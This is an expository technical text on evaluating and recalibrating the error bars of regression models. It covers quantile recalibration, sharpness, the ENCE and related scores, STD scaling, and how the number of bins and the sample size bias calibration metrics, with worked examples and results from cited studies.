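Before recalibration, the 90% intervals fail the coverage check because they contain only 71% of outcomes overall. They contain practically all of the quiet outcomes but only 42% of the noisy ones. Quantile recalibration corrects the overall coverage by widening every 90% interval from 1.645 to 3.85 stated standard deviations on each side.

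| | Quiet cases | Noisy cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation | 1 | 3 | – |
| Stated standard deviation | 3 | 1 | – |
| Recalibrated 90% interval | ±11.5 | ±3.85 | – |
| Coverage of that interval | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Recalibrated 50% interval | ±1.50 | ±0.50 | – |
| Coverage of that interval | 87% | 13% | 50% |

With enough calibration data, the calibration curve is a perfect diagonal. But the intervals are still three times as wide for the quiet cases as for the noisy ones, because the recalibration map scales both by the same factor.

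This matters whenever a decision depends on which error bar is larger. Levi and colleagues mention the Kalman filter, a common method for tracking moving objects, which needs the variance of each position measurement to combine it with earlier ones. The best weights for combining one quiet and one noisy measurement of the same position are 90% and 10%, which give a standard deviation of 0.95. The swapped error bars reverse the weights and give a standard deviation of 2.70. A plain average, which ignores the error bars, would give 1.58. Recalibration doesn't help, because the weights depend only on the ratio of the two variances.

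Swapped error bars, however, still contain information about which cases are noisy. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, calls this property resolution, the ability of forecasts to distinguish between different outcomes. Anyone who compared the errors of the two groups would notice the swap and could correct it completely. Random error bars can't be corrected this way, because they contain no information about which cases are noisy.

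### The same cancellation in real forecasts

A milder form of the problem occurs in current forecasting models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 large pretrained networks on 55 dataset configurations. These networks forecast new time series without further training. For some pairs of model and dataset, the pooled coverage looked good, but grouping the forecasts by the value of a predicted quantile revealed large errors. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile, instead of the expected 10%. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the measured speeds were above its 0.9 quantile, where 10% were also expected. The errors for high and low predictions had opposite signs, so they cancelled in the pooled coverage.

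Recalibrating with one map barely changed this pattern. In these two cases, grouping by predicted quantile added 0.041 and 0.040 to the average coverage error before recalibration, and 0.038 in both cases afterwards. Across the 42 configurations with enough data, isotonic recalibration cut the pooled coverage error by 37% but the error within groups by only 15%. The paper also proves that, for some specially constructed forecasts, every map that brings the pooled error to zero raises the error within groups by almost 0.5.

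### The reply from sharpness

Forecasters knew before 2019 that uniform PIT values are not enough. Hamill warned of this in 2001 in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, and Gneiting and colleagues asked for sharpness as well as calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues also wrote that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, and proposed the average predicted variance as a sharpness score alongside their calibration score. Zelikman, Healy and colleagues therefore replied in *CRUDE* (2020) that the objection by Levi and colleagues "neglects the distinction between calibration and sharpness".

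In the swapped example, the fault does show up in the sharpness of the 90% intervals. The correct model's intervals extend 3.29 on average to either side of the mean, and a constant interval with 90% coverage extends 3.85. The swapped model's recalibrated intervals extend 7.69, so its error bars are worse than using the constant interval for every case.

The swapped model's fault affects its sharpness only after recalibration has corrected its coverage. Before recalibration, the model gives half the cases a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3, as the correct model does, so the two are equally sharp by any measure.

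Zelikman and colleagues' results on the Power benchmark show how much difference this can make. Their recalibration method replaces the assumed bell curve with the distribution of z-scores from a calibration set. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the calibration error is the root-mean-square gap in coverage.

| Model | Sharpness before | Calibration error before | Sharpness after | Calibration error after |
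|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.087 | 0.160 | 1.347 | 0.012 |
| Network with dropout | 0.112 | 0.138 | 0.283 | 0.015 |
| NGBoost (decision trees) | 0.194 | 0.024 | 0.236 | 0.015 |
| Variational network | 0.236 | 0.016 | 0.242 | 0.015 |

The Gaussian process looked the sharpest of the four models before recalibration and was by far the least sharp afterwards, when all four had similar coverage errors. The table doesn't show why, but the Gaussian process's predicted means may have been inaccurate, or its error bars may have been large for the wrong cases. Either fault widens the recalibrated intervals.

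Zelikman and colleagues also report that the 2018 method gave less sharp forecasts than theirs in 44 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. This is weak evidence about the definition of calibration, because for normal forecasts the step-shaped version of the 2018 map and their method produce the same distribution from the same calibration set. The difference must therefore come from how they implemented the map. One possible cause is that the PIT values of very overconfident models round to exactly 0 or 1.

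### Forecasts that are sharper than the truth

Ranking forecasts by sharpness can also put the wrong one first. Gneiting and colleagues give a recipe for forecasts that have uniform PIT values and a smaller average variance than the true distributions. Here, the resulting forecast is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with variances 1 and 3 for a quiet case and 3 and 9 for a noisy one. The table compares this blended forecast with the other three. All four have perfect pooled coverage at every level.

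| Forecast | Average half-width, 50% interval | Average half-width, 90% interval | Average variance | 90% coverage, quiet and noisy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.35 | 3.29 | 5.0 | 90%, 90% |
| Constant | 1.08 | 3.85 | 5.0 | 100%, 80% |
| Swapped, recalibrated | 1.00 | 7.69 | 22.8 | 100%, 80% |
| Blended | 1.19 | 3.17 | 4.0 | 98%, 82% |

The blended forecast is sharper than the correct one on all three measures, although its intervals are too wide for quiet cases and too narrow for noisy ones. It is sharper because it narrows the noisy intervals more than it widens the quiet ones, and this does not worsen pooled coverage.

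At the 50% level, the first three rows rank in reverse order, and the swapped forecast looks the sharpest. The average variance, the score Kuleshov and colleagues proposed, detects the swapped forecast but can't distinguish the correct forecast from the constant one. Gneiting and colleagues prove that a constant forecast with perfect pooled coverage has a variance at least as large as the average true variance, and that the two are equal when all the true means are equal, as they are here.

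Maximising sharpness is sound under a stronger definition of calibration, called auto-calibration. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proves that the true distribution given the available information is the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast. The proof uses a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. For auto-calibrated forecasts, the expected score depends only on how concentrated the forecasts are, so the forecast with the best expected score is also the sharpest.

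This result doesn't justify comparing forecasts by interval width. The swapped and blended forecasts are not auto-calibrated. The constant forecast is, yet its 50% intervals are narrower than the correct ones. This doesn't contradict the result, because the proof measures sharpness with the scoring rule, not the width of a single interval. Tsyplakov also points out that perfect auto-calibration may be impossible in practice, which makes the principle hard to apply.

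### What a comparison of widths needs

An average half-width of 7.69 can only be judged against a baseline. It looks poor beside 3.85, the half-width obtained by giving every case the same interval, which anyone with a calibration set can compute. This constant forecast is therefore an easy test for error bars that vary from case to case, and at the 90% level it would have exposed the random error bars in the simulation. Kuleshov and colleagues did not publish such a comparison. Their main table of benchmark results lists accuracy and calibration error but not sharpness.

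Beating the constant forecast doesn't show how much better a forecast could be. Tsyplakov constructs a series in which each value looks like an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance 1, but is mostly a scrambled version of the previous value, plus a little noise. A forecaster who always issues that normal distribution has uniform PIT values, and the usual tests find no dependence between them. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, a forecaster who knows the scrambling rule can issue intervals a tenth as wide. Only a comparison with this second forecaster would show that the first one's intervals are wider than necessary.

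In *Evaluating density forecasts*, Mitchell and Wallis objected that the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues has some unrealistic features. According to Tsyplakov, Mitchell and Wallis count a series of forecasts as completely calibrated if its PIT values are independent as well as uniform. Requiring independence can expose forecasts that neglect the recent past, but it doesn't expose the swapped error bars when quiet and noisy cases arrive in random order, because the recalibrated PIT values are then both uniform and independent.

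Average widths also give no information about individual cases. The constant and swapped forecasts have the same coverage in both groups at the 90% level, even though their intervals for quiet cases differ by a factor of three. Someone using a particular error bar needs to know whether cases with similar error bars had errors of that size, and checking this requires grouping the cases.

Variance calibration groups forecasts by their predicted variance, and it rejects the random, swapped and blended forecasts. Part of Levi and colleagues' objection to probabilistic calibration still applies, because a constant forecast with the right variance passes. They therefore measure how much the predicted standard deviations vary, alongside their calibration score. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) adds that a model with poor predicted means can pass if its variances are large enough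 to account for the errors.

### When one map is enough

Levi and colleagues also tested the 2018 algorithm on a KITTI detector whose uncertainty branch was trained instead of left random. The detector's error bars were too small but increased with the actual errors. Quantile recalibration then reduced Levi and colleagues' own variance-based error by about as much as their simpler method did. They concluded that the algorithm "still shows good results", although they consider the definition flawed.

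The swapped example shows why both findings can be true. If a model correctly gives noisy cases three times the standard deviation of quiet ones, but both standard deviations are half what they should be, the map restores the correct distributions for both groups. If the ratio is wrong, the map corrects the average coverage but not the ratio.

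## Comparing predicted variance with squared error, and rescaling it

Levi and colleagues test variance calibration by grouping cases with similar predicted variances into bins and comparing each bin's predicted variance with its mean squared error. They use bins because a network almost never predicts exactly the same variance twice.

### From sorted cases to the ENCE

1. Sort the test cases by predicted standard deviation.
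2. Cut the sorted list into N bins with the same number of cases in each.
3. In each bin, compute the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average predicted variance, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted means.
4. Plot RMSE against RMV, with one point per bin. For a calibrated model the points lie near the diagonal.
5. Average the relative gaps to get the expected normalized calibration error:

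$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}(j)-\mathrm{RMSE}(j)|}{\mathrm{RMV}(j)}.$$

Here are 300 invented temperature forecasts in three bins of 100.

| Bin | RMV | RMSE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error bars | 1.0 °C | 1.3 °C | 30% |
| Middle | 2.0 °C | 2.2 °C | 10% |
| Largest error bars | 4.0 °C | 3.6 °C | 10% |

The ENCE is 16.7%. On the plot, the first two points are above the diagonal (overconfident) and the third is below it. The points rise from left to right, so larger error bars go with larger errors, though the errors grow more slowly than the error bars.

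Levi and colleagues divide by the RMV because we expect larger errors where the predicted variance is larger. The division makes the score independent of units, but it also penalizes error bars that are too narrow more than error bars that are too wide by the same factor. A bin whose standard deviations are half the right size has a gap of 100%, while one whose standard deviations are twice the right size has a gap of only 50%. The gap can't exceed 100% when error bars are too wide, so a model with infinitely wide error bars scores an ENCE of 1, but it has no upper limit when they are too narrow.

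### Why a constant error bar scores zero

A constant standard deviation equal to the RMSE over the whole population gives an ENCE of zero, apart from chance. To detect such forecasts, Levi and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the predicted standard deviations divided by their mean:

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\mu_\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\sigma_t-\mu_\sigma)^2}{T-1}}.$$

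It is zero for the constant forecast, and they say that ideally it should be high.

A high coefficient of variation shows only that the error bars vary, not that they vary with the errors. Levi and colleagues' own simulation happens to illustrate this. Its random error bars range from 1 to 10, exactly ten times the range of the true standard deviations, so both have a coefficient of variation of about 0.47 and are equally good by this measure.

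The ENCE does separate the random error bars from the true standard deviations. If the network's means are exact, binning by the random error bars gives an RMSE of about 0.61 in every bin, however large the error bars in that bin are. With narrow bins, their ENCE is then about 84%, compared with zero for the true standard deviations. The two metrics should therefore be read together, starting with the ENCE, because the coefficient of variation is informative only once the ENCE is low.

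### Squared units and z-scores

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) use a similar score, without the square roots or the division, in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*. Their uncertainty calibration error (UCE) is the absolute difference between the mean squared error and the mean predicted variance in each bin, averaged across bins with each weighted by its share of the cases. The bins have equal width instead of equal numbers of cases.

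If we keep the three bins above for simplicity, the gaps are 0.69, 0.84 and 3.04 square degrees, and the UCE is 1.52. Two thirds of it comes from the bin with the largest error bars, while most of the ENCE came from the bin with the smallest. Converting the forecasts to Fahrenheit would more than triple the UCE but leave the ENCE unchanged. Wibbeke and colleagues also note that the UCE is more sensitive to outliers.

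UCE depends on scale, so its values from different tasks are hard to compare. Laves and colleagues trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout on four medical tasks, with all outcomes rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows their results for one type of network, ResNet-101. The last column gives the constant by which they multiplied the predicted standard deviations to correct them.

| Task | Mean squared error | UCE before correction | UCE after correction | Constant |
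|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tumour cells in breast tissue | 0.64% | 0.49% | 0.20% | 2.37 |
| Age from hand scans | 0.53% | 0.28% | 0.06% | 1.40 |
| Position of a surgical instrument | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 3.50 |
| Position and angle of a needle | 0.20% | 0.17% | 0.02% | 2.14 |

Before correction, the instrument network has by far the lowest UCE, yet its error bars needed the most widening. Its UCE is as large as its mean squared error, which is the UCE it would have if it predicted zero variance for every input.

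Another variant replaces the two separate averages with the variance of the z-scores, which should be 1 both over all cases and within each bin. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, defines a z-variance error (ZVE) from the variances v₁ to v_N of the z-scores in the bins:

$$\mathrm{ZVE} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|\ln v_j|\right).$$

A perfect ZVE score is 1. Because of the logarithm, a variance that is four times too large affects the score as much as one that is four times too small, which is not true of the ENCE.

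Z-scores also pair each error with its own error bar, which matters when we pool all cases. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), Pernot simulated 5,000 cases with correct error bars and then shuffled the error bars among the cases. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average predicted variance, since shuffling changes neither quantity. The variance of the z-scores rose from 1.02 to 53.8, because some large errors now had tiny error bars.

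However, constant bias does not affect the variance of z-scores. If every forecast is one standard deviation too warm but otherwise calibrated, the z-scores have a variance of 1 and pass the check, even though their mean square is 2 and the ENCE is 41%. The check therefore also needs a test of whether the z-scores average zero.

### One constant for every standard deviation

To recalibrate, Levi and colleagues multiply every predicted standard deviation by the same constant s and leave the predicted means alone. They call this STD scaling, by analogy with temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier by dividing its raw scores by one fitted constant. They choose the s that gives the best log score on the calibration set.

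For normal forecasts we can find the best s by hand. Write z_i for the z-scores of the n calibration cases before scaling. Apart from terms that don't involve s, the total log score (lower is better) is

$$L(s) = n\log s + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2.$$

The first term penalises wide error bars and the second penalises narrow ones. The derivative is

$$\frac{n}{s} - \frac{1}{s^3}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2,$$

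and it is zero when

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2.$$

The best s² is the mean squared z-score, as Laves and colleagues also found, so it can be calculated without iterative optimisation. If errors are typically twice as large as the predicted standard deviations, s is 2.

Levi and colleagues print a different objective. In the 2019 version it is

$$\frac{n}{2}\log s - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i^2}{2s^2},$$

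and the 2022 journal version repeats it. This has no minimum. Both terms fall without limit as s approaches zero, so minimising it would shrink the error bars to nothing. Correcting only the minus sign isn't enough either, because the factor of one half would then make s² twice the mean squared z-score and every error bar 41% too wide. Levi and colleagues fitted constants above 1 to overconfident forecasts, so they can't have minimised the printed formula. It is probably a misprint, but anyone who implements the method from the paper should use the formula for L(s) above.

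Estimating a single constant takes little data. With 1,000 independent calibration cases and normal errors, the standard error of s is about 2%. On the breast tissue task, which had only 600 calibration images, Laves and colleagues compared STD scaling with a small neural network that learned a more flexible correction. For one of their models (DenseNet-201), STD scaling raised the UCE from 0.11% to 0.15%, and the flexible correction raised it to 0.36%.

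Scaling by a constant doesn't change the ratios between error bars. In the example with 300 forecasts, if the standard deviations hardly vary within each bin, the mean squared z-scores are 1.69, 1.21 and 0.81. Their average is 1.24, which makes s about 1.11. Scaling lowers the ENCE from 17% to 12%. The first bin's gap shrinks from 30% to 17%, but the last bin's gap grows from 10% to 19% because its error bars were already too wide.

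### Trained error bars on road scenes

Levi and colleagues ran their main test on an object detector called R-FCN. They first trained it without any uncertainty output on COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 everyday photographs. They then added the uncertainty branch and trained it for 1,000 steps on COCO with the rest of the network frozen, so the detector lost no accuracy. Finally, they fitted s on one part of the KITTI road scenes and tested on another. They report the ENCE for each of the four numbers that describe a bounding box.

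| Output | Before | After STD scaling | After quantile recalibration | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 12.6% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 0.26 |

Before recalibration, all the points on the plots were above the diagonal, so the first column is also the average amount by which the actual errors exceeded the predicted ones. The fitted constants were between 1.1 and 1.2. Part of this overconfidence may come from the change of dataset, since the uncertainty branch was trained only on COCO.

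STD scaling did better on width and height, and quantile recalibration did better on the two positions. Levi and colleagues prefer STD scaling because it is simpler. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because for normal forecasts the two methods change the standard deviations in nearly the same way. The step-shaped quantile map turns each forecast into the predicted mean plus the predicted standard deviation times the calibration z-scores. It therefore also multiplies every standard deviation by one constant, the standard deviation of those z-scores, which equals s when the z-scores average zero. This is why neither correction changes the coefficient of variation. The gap between 8.4% and 12.6% for width must come from bias in the predictions or from implementation details, such as how the map behaves between its points.

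One such detail, the integral Levi and colleagues print for the variance of the recalibrated distribution, looks doubtful because it is valid only for non-negative quantities, and box coordinates can be negative. The unchanged coefficients of variation suggest that they handled this correctly in their code, perhaps by shifting the distributions first.

The ENCE uses only the mean and variance, so it gives the quantile map no credit for also correcting the shape of the distribution.

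### When the ratio is wrong

The swapped error bars from the previous section, with a stated standard deviation of 3 for quiet cases and 1 for noisy ones, affect each score differently. Here the two groups serve as the bins.

| | Before STD scaling | After STD scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 5 | 5 |
| Average predicted variance | 5 | 22.8 |
| Mean squared z-score | 4.56 | 1 |
| ENCE | 1.33 | 0.62 |
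| ZVE | 9 | 9 |

Before scaling, the average predicted variance equals the mean squared error, so the miscalibration shows up only in the mean squared z-score, not in a comparison of those two averages. After scaling, the mean squared z-score is 1, but the average predicted variance is more than four times too large. This z-score result is not evidence that the error bars are good, because STD scaling sets the mean squared z-score of the calibration set to 1 for any error bars, even random ones.

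An ENCE of 1.33 is worse than the score for infinitely wide error bars. Scaling by 2.13 more than halves it, although the noisy cases still have error bars a third as wide as those of the quiet ones. The score improves because scaling makes the narrow error bars less wrong and the wide ones more wrong, and the ENCE penalises excess width less than excess narrowness. A larger scaling factor s would reduce the ENCE further, to a minimum of 0.44 at s = 3. The ZVE, which penalises both faults equally, stays at 9 throughout this range.

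For the random error bars in Levi and colleagues' simulation, the same kind of calculation gives an ENCE of about 52% after scaling, down from 84%. Their plots also remain far from the diagonal. The ENCE can therefore still be used to detect useless error bars after recalibration, but it can fall a lot without the error bars becoming more informative.

### When the shape is wrong

A forecast can also have the right variance for every case and still give the wrong intervals. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the model predicts their variance perfectly. The ENCE is zero, the mean squared z-score is 1, and STD scaling changes nothing, but intervals computed as though the errors were normal have the wrong coverage.

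| Nominal level | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% |
| 90% | 90.2% |
| 95% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 97.4% |

The 90% interval has almost exactly the right coverage by luck, while outcomes fall outside the 99% interval 2.6 times as often as they should. No other constant would correct all the intervals. For example, multiplying the standard deviations by 1.26 would give the 99% interval the right coverage, but the 50% interval would then contain 70% of outcomes. The quantile map corrects them because it estimates the shape of the errors from the calibration set.

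Something similar may explain a result from Laves and colleagues. Before scaling, the 90% intervals of one of their age models contained only about half the outcomes. After scaling, the 99% intervals contained about 99% of outcomes in every experiment, but some of the narrower intervals were too wide. They suggest that the calibration sets were too small and that the assumption of a normal distribution was too strong.

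For an unbiased model, variance calibration is the same as auto-calibration only if the assumed shape of the error distribution is also right. The Laplace example therefore also contradicts *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) by Busk, Jørgensen and colleagues, which claims that the two are exactly the same whenever the model is unbiased.

### A comparison on chemical data

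Chemists adopted this approach early, under the name error-based calibration. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) compared it with three other popular scores: the miscalibration area, the log score, and Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether larger errors go with larger error bars.

The first test used simulated errors with a known fault. The errors were 25% too large for the half of the cases with smaller error bars and 20% too small for the other half. Each half had a miscalibration area of 0.07, but the area for all cases together was close to zero. The plot of RMSE against RMV showed the fault clearly.

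The same thing happened with real models. They trained nine random forests to predict logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, and used the spread of the trees' predictions as the error bar. They tested each forest on 5,000 molecules, grouped into bins of 250, and fitted a line to the points on the plot. A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

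| Training molecules | Slope | Intercept | Miscalibration area | Rank correlation | Rank correlation expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 150,000 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The forest trained on 1,000 molecules has a miscalibration area of zero but the worst slope. Its small error bars are too small and its large ones are too large, and these errors cancel in the miscalibration area.

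The last column shows how little we can learn from a raw rank correlation. Even when the error bars are perfect, large ones often come with small errors, so the correlation stays low. Rasmussen and colleagues calculated the correlation expected in that case by drawing random errors from the predicted distributions a thousand times. The correlation also depends on the test cases. In one toy problem, it was 0.05 for inputs within the training range and 0.65 for the same network when they added inputs from outside that range.

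The same simulation provides a reference value for the log score, which on its own mainly tracks accuracy. The score improved from 1.42 for the forest trained on 1,000 molecules to 1.11 for the one trained on 150,000, but both values were about two standard deviations above what calibrated error bars would have given. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the second forest's error bars fitted its errors any better.

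Rasmussen and colleagues conclude that error-based calibration is the best of the four. Their case is strong for detecting errors that cancel between small and large error bars, which the method was designed to find, but weaker for other faults. They prefer the plot to any summary of it, and one of their results supports this preference. A neural network trained on 10,000 molecules had a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −0.05, both close to ideal, but the points were so scattered that the line explained only 31% of their variation. Over most of the range, the size of the error bar had no clear relation to the size of the error.

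On a second dataset, which covers the energy needed to remove an electron from metal compounds, one network passed the pooled z-score check despite being miscalibrated. Its z-scores had a variance of 1.03, but the slope was 0.27 because its large error bars were far too large. Its log score was also what one would expect from a calibrated model.

### Corrections with more than one constant

When the points on the plot follow a straight line with the wrong slope, the line itself can serve as the correction. Rasmussen and colleagues fit it on a validation set and replace each predicted standard deviation σ with

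$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \text{slope}\cdot\sigma + \text{intercept}.$$

This doesn't assume normal errors. After rescaling, the 95% confidence interval of every bin's RMSE included the diagonal for one of the models of the metal compounds. For the 300 temperature forecasts, a fitted line with slope 0.76 and intercept 0.6 lowers the ENCE to 3%, compared with 12% for STD scaling, though a close fit is to be expected with two parameters and only three points. A line with slope −1 and intercept 4 completely corrects the swapped error bars. However, a line with a negative intercept can turn very small error bars into negative standard deviations.

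Busk and colleagues used isotonic regression to fit an increasing function from the predicted variances to the squared errors of an ensemble of networks that predicts the energies of molecules. This gave better results than using one constant. With the swapped error bars, the squared errors fall as the stated variance rises. An increasing function can't fit that pattern, so isotonic regression would merge the two groups and give every case a standard deviation of √5. Random error bars would also become constant. The ENCE would then be zero even though the error bars were uninformative, which the coefficient of variation would reveal by also falling to zero.

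Levi and colleagues considered isotonic regression of the standard deviations but rejected it, partly because it overfits more easily and partly because it imposes a smallest and a largest standard deviation. An unusual case with a very large predicted error bar would get the largest value seen during calibration. They acknowledge that other tasks may need more complex methods than theirs.

### Small ensembles and recent use

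In atomistic modelling, where networks stand in for expensive quantum calculations of molecules and materials, a common error bar is the spread of an ensemble. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* recommends correcting it with one constant, found from the mean squared z-score as above, but with an adjustment when the ensemble is small. The spread of a few networks is itself a noisy estimate. Sometimes the members agree by chance, and dividing by that tiny spread produces a huge z-score. For an ensemble of M members, the adjusted formula is

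$$s^2 = \frac{M-3}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 - \frac{1}{M}.$$

With five members and a mean squared z-score of 4, s falls from 2 to 1.34. The formula needs at least four members. The target variance of the z-scores also changes. For normal errors, Pernot gives it as (M − 1)/(M − 3), which is 2 rather than 1 for five members. Someone who applied the adjustment and then checked for a variance of 1 would wrongly conclude that the ensemble was still overconfident.

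The same paper suggests drawing the plot with logarithmic axes. Multiplying all the error bars by a constant then shifts the points sideways without changing their pattern, so one can see before recalibrating whether a constant will be enough. It will be if the points lie on a line parallel to the diagonal; otherwise the correction has to vary from case to case. Dai and colleagues also recommend using logarithms for the binning, because chemical data often have many very small variances that would fall into one bin. Taking logarithms changes bins of equal width but not bins with equal numbers of cases, as in the ENCE, because it keeps the variances in the same order.

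Both the plot and the score are still used. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity* (2026) applies them to chemicals that regulators have to assess, and finds that the average error rises in line with the average stated uncertainty. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (2023), networks that predict a mean and a variance were well calibrated according to the ENCE, but their error bars did poorly on two measures of how well they generalise to unseen data.

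## How bins, sample size and large errors distort the scores

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ENCE of zero, because the RMSE in each bin is calculated from a limited number of errors. The coverage score and the classifier's ECE also have a noise floor, but the ENCE's is harder to calculate because it depends on the distribution of the errors, which is usually unknown.

### Squared errors have no upper limit

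For a yes-or-no outcome, the noise has a known limit. With 100 days in a bin, the standard deviation of the observed frequency of rain is at most 5 percentage points, whatever the true chance of rain. We can also estimate the noise from the observed frequency and subtract it.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared several versions of the ECE on simulated classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The ordinary ECE was most inflated for perfectly calibrated models, and a version that subtracts the noise in each bin was less biased. The bias also affects the choice of recalibration method. For ten image classifiers, choosing by the ordinary ECE gave the best of three methods only three times, while choosing by a version that adapts the number of bins to the data gave the best method seven times.

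A squared error can be arbitrarily large, and the noise in a bin's mean squared error depends on the fourth power of the errors. The kurtosis, κ, is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their variance. For an unbiased model, the mean squared error of k cases has a relative standard deviation of √((κ − 1)/k). The table includes Student's t distributions, which are bell-shaped and have heavier tails when they have fewer "degrees of freedom".

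| Distribution of the errors | κ | Noise in the mean squared error of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 14% |
| Laplace | 6 | 22% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 28% |
| Student's t, 4 or fewer | infinite | no finite value |

Estimating κ from the data is little help with heavy tails, because the estimate itself depends on a handful of the largest errors.

### The square-root law

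We can calculate the floor for normal errors. Suppose that M test cases fall into N equal bins of k = M/N cases, all the error bars in a bin have the same standard deviation σ, and σ is correct.

1. The bin's mean squared error divided by σ² has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/k).
2. Taking the square root halves small relative deviations, so RMSE/σ has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2k).
3. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s has an average absolute value of s√(2/π).

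The expected ENCE of a perfectly calibrated model is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi k}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{\pi M}}.$$

In 2023, Pernot found this dependence on the square root of the number of bins, using simulations for the ENCE and a derivation for a simpler score. With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, the formula gives a score of 4.8% even when there is no miscalibration. In later simulations with normal errors, Pernot fitted a constant of 0.56 in front of √(N/M), which agrees with 1/√π.

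The ENCE floor depends only on the number of cases per bin. It is about 10% with 30 cases per bin, 5.6% with 100 and 1.8% with 1,000. The 300 temperature forecasts in the previous section had 100 cases per bin, so their ENCE of 17% was well above the floor. A straight-line correction lowered it to 3%, below the floor, because two parameters can closely fit three noisy points.

Small changes to the formula also affect the floor. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses 15 bins with equal numbers of cases but compares variances instead of their square roots, and still calls the result ENCE. Omitting the square root in step 2 doubles the floor, which for 5,000 cases would be 6.2% instead of 3.1%.

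### Bias when calibration is poor, noise when it is good

If the error bars are far too wide, every bin has an RMSE below its RMV. The gaps all have the same sign, so their average absolute value measures the bias of the error bars. If the error bars are correct, the gaps are positive in some bins and negative in others, and their average absolute value measures only how much the bins scatter.

The table shows the expected ENCE for 5,000 cases with normal errors, calculated in the same way as the floor.

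| Error bars | 10 bins | 50 bins | 150 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.5% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| 5% too wide | 5.0% | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| 25% too wide | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.7% |

The scores in the bottom row hardly change with the number of bins. Pernot found the same pattern in simulations and concluded that the ENCE is good at detecting poor calibration. After recalibration, researchers often use it to compare models that are already nearly calibrated, but it works badly for this. With 150 bins, correct error bars and slightly wide ones get almost the same score.

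Using very few bins reduces the noise but allows real errors to cancel inside each bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves, for a related score that measures departures from a uniform distribution, that binning can only lower the true calibration error. Advice on the number of bins varies. Pernot cites an argument for using the square root of the number of cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), which studies classifiers, cites a proposal to use the cube root. It also shows that the bias disappears with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. For 5,000 regression cases, the square root gives 71 bins and a floor of 6.7%, while the cube root gives 17 bins and a floor of 3.3%.

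Many researchers use 15 bins regardless of sample size. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) does so for consistency across its methods, while acknowledging Pernot's results on bins and outliers. A fixed number of bins makes scores comparable on one test set, but not across test sets of different sizes.

### Extrapolating to zero bins

Pernot's remedy is to calculate the ENCE for many values of N, the number of bins, plot it against √N, and extend a fitted straight line back to N = 0. For a calibrated model, the line should pass through zero. If the 95% confidence interval of the intercept excludes zero, the test rejects calibration.

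Pernot tried this on Busk and colleagues' predictions of the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms, for 13,885 molecules from QM9, a standard chemical dataset. Busk and colleagues had already recalibrated the error bars and reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins, which they considered low. For normal errors, the square-root law gives a floor of 1.9%. Pernot's line had an intercept of 1.9%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the error bars were close to calibrated but not perfect.

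The line was also a third steeper than the law predicts for normally distributed errors, which suggests that the errors had heavier tails. The line fitted only with more than about 20 bins. With fewer bins, several very large errors among the cases with the largest error bars raised the score of one bin that had a large weight in the average.

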